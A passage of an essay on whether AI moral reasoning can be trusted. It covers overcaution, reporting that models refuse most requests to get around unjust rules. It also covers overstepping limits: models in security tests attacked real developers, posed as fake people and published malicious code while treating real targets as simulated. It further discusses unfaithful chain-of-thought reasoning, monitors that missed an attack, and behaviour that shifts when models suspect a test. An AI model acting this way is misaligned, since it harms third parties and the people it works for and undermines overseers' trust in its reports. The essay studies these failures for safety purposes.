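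Evidence from language models has since strengthened their argument. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. *A moral Turing test* reports that participants often could not tell a model's justifications from a person's, and that they agreed more with those they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual author. These ratings measure how good an argument seems to readers. The experts' criteria in MoReBench are a stricter check on whether reasons support a verdict, but they too apply only to what the model has written.

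Agreement with ethicists is still worth measuring, because if most of them reject a program's answers on easy cases, there is no need to examine it further. Anyone can also trace how the Andersons' program reached an answer, so the Andersons did not rely on agreement alone.

### Tracing and proving explicit rules

One principle that the Andersons' program learned determines when a car should take over from its driver. It compares taking over with leaving the driver in control on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing harm to people. In one case, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking over would score 2 points better on the speed limit but 2 points worse on both autonomy and preventing harm. One clause favours taking over if doing so scores at least 1 point better on the speed limit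 and no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm. This case fails the second requirement and no other clause applies, so the driver keeps control.

If the passenger were well, the difference on preventing harm would be 0, and the same clause would have the car take over. An inspector can therefore confirm that the passenger's condition decided the case. The program also links each clause to the cases it came from, so the inspector can see which of the ethicists' judgements the clause is based on.

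A trace like this explains a single decision. Formal verification can prove that a program has some property in every situation within a defined range. In one common method, model checking, a second program checks whether the property holds in every state the first can reach. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues gave a software agent a ranking of ethical principles and proved that it always chose the most ethical plan available, given the information it had.

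A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a robot has three options, and each may or may not injure someone, disobey a patient or damage the robot. Each option then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible situations. The robot's rules treat injury as the worst fault, then disobedience, then damage. The checker runs the robot's decision program on all 512 situations and confirms that it never picks an option when there is a better one under these rules. Real programs have many more states, partly because information can arrive in different orders, but the method is the same.

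Bremner and colleagues (2019), including Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, formally verified the ethical reasoning in a robot's controller in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. As in Winfield's earlier robots, a separate layer simulates the results of possible actions. A program with explicit beliefs and rules then chooses between the actions and logs each step, so that after an accident investigators can read which beliefs and rule it used. According to the team, nobody had done this for such a controller before.

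The proof does not show that the rules are good or that the robot's beliefs are true. If the rules ranked the robot's own safety above a patient's, a checker would confirm that the robot always puts its own safety first. And if the simulation wrongly predicts that a patient will stay in her chair, the robot can choose the option its rules rank best and still let her fall.

Even if a robot has good rules and true beliefs, engineers may prove the wrong property. When Winfield's rescue robot wavered between two robots in danger, no other action was better than the one it chose at each moment, so it would have passed a check of its individual choices. Engineers can also use a model checker to examine whole sequences of actions, for example to prove that the robot always reaches someone if it has time, but they must first think to check that property.

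A proof would have been more useful against the tampering that Vanderelst and Winfield tried. Their one-line change made the assistant break its original rule, and a checker would have found the violation. But the check protects people only if someone reruns it on the code the robot is using.

### Learning reasons from corrections

All these methods need rules that somebody can read, but writing a complete set by hand is hard. Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a robot that learns its reasons from a person who corrects it. They start with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. They then add a component that identifies the moral reasons in a situation, derives obligations from them, and rules out any action that violates those obligations. The person, whom they call the moral judge, gives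 feedback on particular cases, and the component revises its reasons accordingly.

Suppose a delivery robot drives past a patient who has fallen, because its only rule is to deliver on time. The judge tells it that it should have stopped because the patient had fallen. The program adds a rule that a fall is a reason to stop, and ranks it above punctuality. If the judge had only taken away some reward, the robot would have had to work out whether the mistake concerned the patient, the corridor or its speed. The correction also makes later explanations faithful. When the robot says that it stopped because someone fell, it names the fact it used to derive the obligation.

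That guarantee covers only part of what the robot does. If several actions are permissible, the robot chooses between them using what it learned from rewards, and its moral rules do not explain that choice. It also has to distinguish a patient who has fallen from one who is tying a shoelace. A real robot would probably do this with a system trained on images, whose workings nobody can read the way they can read the moral rules. The robot also learns the judge's mistakes along with the judge's good sense, although it stores both as rules that other people can inspect and dispute.

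### Why a language model's explanation may be unfaithful

A language model contains no such list of rules. If it generates a verdict and then an explanation, the explanation is text that plausibly follows the verdict. The explanation doesn't have to be based on how the model reached the verdict, so it may just be what people usually say to support similar verdicts.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This makes a faithful explanation more likely, because the model calculates its answer partly from the reasoning it has written. But the model also uses the question directly, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because a model rewarded for correct answers earns the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions what influenced it.

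In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If a model chose C only when given the hint, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model's stated reasoning is complete. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, training led models to use hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

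Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Low faithfulness is therefore not inevitable, and a hospital could reasonably consider faithfulness when choosing a model.

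How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint, and they acknowledged only 53.9% of those that invited them to defer to someone's opinion. A care robot would often receive such hints, because relatives and staff will tell it what they think it should do. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A patient who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that an inspector could find in the reasoning.

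The percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers and obtained overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. The questions also tested knowledge, not moral judgement, and each hint was a single influence that the researchers had planted. An alert about a patient could depend on a dozen facts that nobody planted, and a model might mention only one of them. The experiments are good evidence that models omit real influences, but they cannot show how often a model's moral explanations are faithful.

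Another method is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If a robot still sends the alert after someone replaces "danger of a stroke" with "no danger" in its reasoning, the danger it wrote about probably wasn't why it sent the alert. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied widely between tasks.

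Research from late 2026 indicates that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. A model that must work through a problem in writing has to write down the important steps, just as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers, but a model that can do the same work internally can leave those steps out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In December, the UK AI Security Institute likewise found that written reasoning was a less reliable guide to newer models. If this continues, the models with the best moral judgement may also be the ones whose written reasons reveal least about how they reached their judgements.

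### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model as it calculates, which is in principle the most direct check on faithfulness. They could look for patterns of activity that correspond to the danger of a stroke and to the son's complaint, weaken each in turn, and see which one the alert depended on.

Nobody can yet check every consideration in a machine's moral decision. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team was turning from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain all of a model's mechanisms, but it had made progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though the team did not yet consider the tools reliable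 enough to be a primary line of defence. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a similar change in his team, which now tests its methods on practical tasks with today's models.

A translation of a model's internal activity also has to be faithful. If a tool reports that a model was "thinking about the patient's health", researchers still need to show that this activity affected the decision, for instance by suppressing it and checking whether the decision changes. A model might also be able to report some of its own activity. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a 2025 paper with evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, so it is too strong to say that a model's account of itself is always invented. But this does not show that a model can reliably report why it made a moral decision.

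### Changing the case

People can also test an explanation without looking inside the machine. If the robot's stated reason for sending an alert is the danger of a stroke, they can give it the same case with a harmless medicine, and then the original case without the son's complaint. If the explanation is right, the first change should normally stop the alert and the second should make no difference.

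Testers must choose their cases carefully. If the patient was also delirious, the robot might send an alert even without any danger of a stroke, though the danger could still have been one of its reasons. A machine may also pass every variation testers try and fail one they didn't think of. But if its verdict changes with something irrelevant, its stated reasons were at best incomplete.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder used this approach in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, giving realistic dilemmas to people and to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates one result with the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no when asked whether to leave the call and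 help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The two answers recommend opposite things, but each could come with a sensible explanation, about commitments to colleagues in the first case and the roommate's needs in the second.

The researchers measured this by asking about a behaviour and then about its opposite. People's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7. The models were also biased towards inaction. They chose to help others 99.25% of the time when helping meant leaving things as they were, for example staying in a useful job that one hates, but only about half the time when it meant doing something. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

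A preference for inaction can be defended morally, since many philosophers think it worse to do harm than to allow it, but a preference for the word "no" has no moral defence. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the study, traces both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without that training had neither. Maier concluded that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees a single answer cannot know that the model would contradict it if someone reversed the question.

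Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an even smaller change, labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", altered models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not stand because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether material that should have no bearing on a moral decision changes a model's answer. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers put each story or picture before a moral question, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and compared the model's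 answer with its answer to the question alone.

In easy cases like that one, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model almost 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the moral option. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any of the models. But in a different test, which asked whether everyday behaviour was wrong, unpleasant stories made a small Gemma model 53 points more likely to answer "wrong" than neutral ones did.

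Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. One model that reasoned before answering wrote that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and it took that mood into account. It was predicting what a person in that mood would do, although the question was what to do.

Most of these models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the largest. The effects are compatible with the finding by Lazar's group that strong models list the same relevant facts despite distractions. If a foul smell still affects a model's verdict, the model's list correctly identifies what matters but doesn't fully explain the decision.

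### Ladders of options

The variations described so far shouldn't change the verdict, but a relevant change should, and in the right direction. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences behave this way. They took statements describing outcomes and made each the middle step of a seven-step ladder, with each step up adding more of whatever made the outcome attractive. A ladder about religious freedom, for instance, might rise from permission to pray at home to full freedom of worship in public.

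The researchers kept 100 ladders whose step order another model had confirmed. They had each model choose between each step and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, and reversed the order of the pair in half the trials. If a model values what the ladder adds, a higher step should never win less often than a lower one against the same statement. Suppose the seven steps win 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20 against one statement. That sequence fails because the fifth step wins less often than the fourth. Each model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 sequences that never fall.

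| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

A version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text scored lowest, at 10.1%. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. Every GPT-5.4 model was more coherent with reasoning, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less so. Size did not reliably predict coherence, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

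The models understood the ladders, choosing the higher step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. Their choices were inconsistent only when they compared the steps with something else. Suppose a model ranks full freedom of worship above a more limited freedom, but chooses the limited freedom over cleaner air and cleaner air over full freedom. If its stated reason for choosing the limited freedom over cleaner air is that religious freedom is important, its other choices cast doubt on that reason.

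Under this score, a sequence can fail because of a single lost trial out of 20, even if the overall trend is clearly upward. The score also passes a sequence in which every step wins equally often, although such a sequence shows no response to the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its sequences but had a statistically reliable trend in only 58.0%, so at least 22% passed without one. Some of these sequences may be sensible, because no amount of one good may outweigh a much greater one, but they are still weaker evidence of coherence than a steady rise.

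Models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom, and best on those about human and animal life. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. Lazar suspects that chatbot training gives a model coherent values only on subjects close to those it covers, and that on other subjects the model relies on the inconsistent values it learned from predicting text. His group has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's explanations would be least reliable on unfamiliar subjects, where people would most need them.

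Lazar does not expect the choices in this experiment to predict what a model would do in a real situation. He values coherence because a model can easily justify either side of a single question. It is much harder to produce justifications that fit together across hundreds of related questions, unless something stable lies behind them.

A hospital could make a model's verdicts more consistent by running it many times on each case and taking the most common one. Lazar asks whether that verdict would be the model's real answer. Whether or not it is, it would be harder to explain, because each run produces its own reasons. As in the discursive dilemma, the reasons given in most runs may not support the verdict given in most runs.

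### People invent reasons too

Brophy replies that people often decide by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. There is good evidence for a version of this claim. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, and passers-by less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Few of the shoppers would have mentioned the smell if asked why they helped. Hospitals don't dismiss nurses who cannot fully explain their judgements, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a robot.

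If the robot feels nothing and nobody proposes to blame it, the patients are the ones who need fair treatment. A hidden influence on a machine's decisions can harm them more than the same influence on a nurse's. A hospital's nurses have different prejudices and notice one another's mistakes. But if the hospital installs the same model in 500 robots, and that model favours patients whose relatives complain, all the robots will share the bias and comparing them will not reveal it.

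People also know roughly what mistakes other people tend to make. A ward manager can guess that a tired nurse will be impatient with a difficult patient, and arrange the shifts accordingly. Experience with people would not have led anyone to expect that a model might reverse its advice because someone reworded a yes-or-no question. Until people know a machine's typical errors as well as they know each other's, they have more reason to check its explanations than a person's.

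A higher standard is also easier for a machine to meet. Engineers can give a model the same case a thousand times with and without the son's complaint, and retrain it if the complaint changes whether it calls the doctor. Nobody can rerun a nurse's decision to find out whether she would have called without the complaint. Lazar adds that human limitations should not restrict what people aim for in AI.

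But the standard can be set too high. If a robot noticed dangerous refusals much more reliably than the night staff but could not explain itself faithfully, a hospital that rejected it would let patients come to harm for the sake of better explanations. The hospital could accept an unexplained suggestion that a nurse look in on a patient, since the nurse will judge the situation for herself. If an alert would disclose a patient's refusal against her wishes, the hospital could require that the decision to send it follow explicit rules, and use the language model only to report the facts. The patient could then read the rule that led to the alert, and check and dispute specific factual claims, such as that she missed two doses.

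## Whether machines act on the moral judgements they give

A robot can give sound moral judgements without acting on them, so a hospital could check every reason its care robot gives and still not know how it will behave. Suppose a nurse asks whether the robot may hide a refused medicine in a patient's food, and it answers that this would deceive the patient and override her refusal. That evening, its task is to see that everyone on the ward has taken their medicine, and it puts the one remaining dose in her soup. The robot's answer was sound, but it did nothing for the patient because it did not govern the robot's conduct.

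People also fail to act on their moral judgements. Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone judges one action best and freely does another. For example, a woman may stay on the sofa because she wants a quiet evening, even though she still thinks she ought to visit her sick uncle.

The comparison with a language model fails because the model may hold no such judgement when it acts. It produces one when asked, but nobody asks during a long task, so it may never consider the question. Some cases look more like weakness of will. In the safety document for its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to serve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Even then, nobody knows whether anything in the model resembles the woman's struggle with herself, so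 advice for weak-willed people may not help its developers.

### Refusing to help with bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models refuse to help people get around rules that do not deserve obedience, which they call defeated rules. A rule can be defeated because it comes from a body with no authority to make it, or because it is unjust or absurd. A sound rule can also be defeated if it is applied unfairly, for instance to things people did before it existed, or if the person asking for help has a good enough reason to break it.

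The researchers divided these four families into 34 kinds of defeat and combined them with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. A language model then wrote requests in the voice of ordinary users, such as a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. In the control cases, the user wanted to evade a rule that was just, legitimate and fairly applied. Automatic checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial person would not see the injustice at once, and cases where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. This left 1,290 cases.

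Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about defeated rules and 4.2% of the control requests, which concerned sound rules. They distinguished the two kinds of rule to some extent, but declined three quarters of the requests they should have helped with. The five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined between 89% and 92% of those requests, and letting the main model reason first made almost no difference. xAI's Grok 4 declined only 42%, but it also helped users evade a third of the sound rules. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did best, though no model helped readily with defeated rules while rarely helping with sound ones.

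The risk of misuse explains some of the refusals. More than half of the requests about defeated rules called for information that someone else could use to cause harm, but the models also refused 59.6% of the other requests.

In 56.5% of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience, and Pattison and colleagues conclude that something regularly overrides the models' ability to reason about rules. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a refusal counted even if the model decided in favour of the rule, and human reviewers found that the model grading the answers gave credit for such discussion too freely. The share of refusals in which the model recognised that the rule was unjust must be smaller, and the study does not measure it.

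Some refusals were also defensible. A model has only the user's word that a landlord's rule is discriminatory, and a careful lawyer might suggest filing a complaint instead of evading the rule. The study counts that suggestion as a refusal. The same suggestion would be much less useful to the journalist, who would have to complain to the censors.

A machine that follows a prescription without its reasons can be expected to refuse blindly. "Do not help people break rules" is usually good advice, because most rules protect somebody or come from someone entitled to make them. When neither is true, that reason for refusing no longer applies. Nobody had told the hospital robot at the fire door the reason for its order, but a language model may write the reason out in full and still refuse in the next sentence. Telling a machine the reasons behind a rule therefore does not ensure that it uses them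 to decide when to apply the rule. Weakening the rule does not ensure this either, as Grok 4's willingness to undermine good rules illustrates.

### An attack on a real person

The opposite failure, in which a model states sound moral judgements but acts harmfully, occurred in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. The institute had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

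In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developers had no part in the test. It posed as a human user when it wrote to them, then invented a second person to vouch for the code. The developers did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and that the model tried permitted methods first. That mistake does not excuse every run, because in some, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, the agent took the harmful route although it had instructions for the intended one.

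While attacking the project, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer, the person in charge of the code, was a "persona" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed this. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

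After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its conduct did not change. With 16 additions, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25.

Other models showed a similar gap. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any unprompted reasoning about harm.

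When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not. It often treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. In 17% of its answers, it argued that the designers of a responsible exercise would never have it attack a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. The moral premise is correct and was a reason to stop, but the model used it as evidence that the maintainer was not real, and so as a reason to continue.

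Järviniemi and colleagues tested how widespread the behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated exercises, repeating each exercise several times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
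| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might have scored differently if the attack had looked easier.

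Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse, as the institute had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models were more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' improvement may therefore reflect either better behaviour in general or a greater ability to recognise tests.

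### Anthropic's account

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. In the case that worried the company most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

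Anthropic had said in July that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company identified two faults, "biased reasoning" in favour of continuing and "recklessness" about the harm this might do.

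The other models in these incidents failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most replays.

The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical.

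Anthropic's assessment of the British incident followed in October and described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from an early point in the task. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when edits made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up. Newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays.

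The early result is the most encouraging one for robot ethics. When a moral consideration appeared in Mythos 5's own reasoning before the attack began, it changed what the model did. Similar facts had no effect when the institute put them into a summary at a later stage. The experiments differ in both timing and placement, so it is unclear which mattered more, but both suggest that a machine needs to raise the moral question early and for itself.

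### What could cause the gap

Sixteen pieces of good evidence that the maintainer was real did not stop Mythos 5's attack, though they should have if it attacked because it sincerely took the setting for fiction. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real, so this kind of failure can occur without a belief that the setting is simulated. That belief still has some influence, because Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replays when the evidence was unambiguous. But it needed far more evidence to accept that a person was real than to accept that a person was not, and a mistake about the setting cannot explain that difference.

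Another possibility is that the models' moral training does not carry over from answering questions to carrying out long, difficult tasks. This fits the contrast between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, and the fact that copies shown the evidence without the task judged it better. But it does not explain why the errors were all in the same direction, since a model that was merely struggling with the task would sometimes mistake a simulated person for a real one.

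Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks would explain the direction of the bias. A model that concludes that its target is fake can carry on and collect the reward, so training could favour that conclusion whether or not it is true. Järviniemi and colleagues think this likely but call their evidence indirect, since they do not know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs. If the rewards were directly teaching the bias, its rate should have risen as training went on, but it did not. The company found no single cause, though adding more training on alignment reduced the bias.

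The most likely explanation combines the last two: pressure to finish the task biases the model's reasoning, and moral training that worked in conversation is too weak in a long task to correct the bias. Researchers could test this with a task that a model can finish only if a certain person is real. If pressure to finish causes the bias, the model should now conclude too readily that the person is real.

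Rewards for finishing tasks cannot explain blind refusal, which leaves the user's task undone. Pattison and colleagues attribute blind refusal to safety training, which teaches models to turn down requests that resemble harmful ones. Still, training seems to have given models habits of both refusing and persisting that the reasons they can state do not reliably control.

### Firmer rules or better judgement

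One response is to rely less on the machine's judgement. The institute's experiment supports this more than the institute emphasises. Mythos 5 attacked in every trial despite being given sixteen facts that counted morally against the attack. One direct order reduced this to three trials in 25, and an order is also easier to check than moral reasons.

Those who favour control also want barriers outside the machine, because a model that disobeys one time in eight needs something else to stop it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Microsoft's draft code likewise puts human control above finishing the task. Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the United States, the sponsors of a proposed AI Kill Switch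 Act said the British findings made the bill more urgent.

The power to stop a machine is useful only if somebody notices a problem in time. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the worst run ended on its own, when the model used up its text allowance while still pressing the developers. Firmer rules would also make blind refusal worse, and the people who write them can make mistakes. The instructions in the British test, for example, forbade the one route the designers meant the model to take.

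One argument for training judgement is that a machine has to decide whether a rule applies. A ban on attacking real people would not have restrained Mythos 5 while it was reasoning that the maintainer was not real. However a rule is worded, a model that bends the facts to suit its task can conclude that the rule does not apply. Training a model to weigh evidence honestly, and to act on the result, would protect people in situations that no rule mentions. It could also reduce blind refusal, which rules cannot do. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which is some evidence that this approach can work, and its constitution for Claude depends on it.

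It is hard to know whether the training has succeeded, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would produce the same test results as one that always behaves well. Training a machine to act on its judgements also makes its behaviour only as good as those judgements. If a care robot wrongly concludes that a patient is confused, the patient is safer if the robot hesitates to act on that conclusion.

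Most developers combine several remedies, because each is weak where another is strong. This strategy is called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether the techniques fail under the same conditions, in which case combining them helps little. Anthropic found an example of shared failure. One of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of harmful conduct, would have missed the package that Mythos 5 published, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the setting as simulated. Safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

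A sensible combination would therefore include barriers that work regardless of the machine's reasoning. A hospital could lock the medicine cupboard against its robot, forbid it to hide drugs in food, and let any nurse switch it off. The robot could still judge when to repeat a reminder or whether to relax a visiting rule for a dying patient's daughter, with a nurse able to reverse the decision. Firm rules suit acts that are grave and easy to identify, while judgement is better where exceptions are common and mistakes are reversible, as with many of the requests that models now blindly refuse.

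### Testing conduct

Even clever moral questions cannot establish how a model will act. UK AISI points out that a test of alignment has to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which is harder than finding out what it can do.

Such a test would give the care robot an ordinary task, such as getting through the evening's medicines, and make it easy to finish the task the wrong way. Otherwise the robot might pass because of practical obstacles, as GPT-5.5 did. Nobody would mention ethics to the robot, but the testers would put the moral question to a separate copy and compare its answer with what the first robot did. They would also vary the facts, so that in some runs the patient had asked the staff to mix the tablet into her food because she finds it hard to swallow. A robot that refused in those runs would be following a fixed rule, and a test with only forbidden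 acts would have given it a perfect score. Some runs should begin late in the task, after several failed attempts, because that is when Mythos 5 was hardest to stop.

The robot must also behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, but cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company has published little about whether Claude does it. In 43% of the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These figures do not show whether the awareness made the models' conduct better or worse. Testers could find out by strengthening or weakening the signs of a test and checking whether the conduct changes.

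A model's behaviour still matters when it suspects that a situation isn't real, because it may be wrong. OpenAI found that its models treated real work inside the company as a simulation in 0.76% of the traffic it examined. A robot that would deceive a patient it took for an actor might one day mistake a real patient for an actor and deceive them too. Hospitals would therefore also have to check records of the robot's ordinary work, which involves no actors. The people affected there may never notice that anything went wrong, as with the false tip in Philadelphia.
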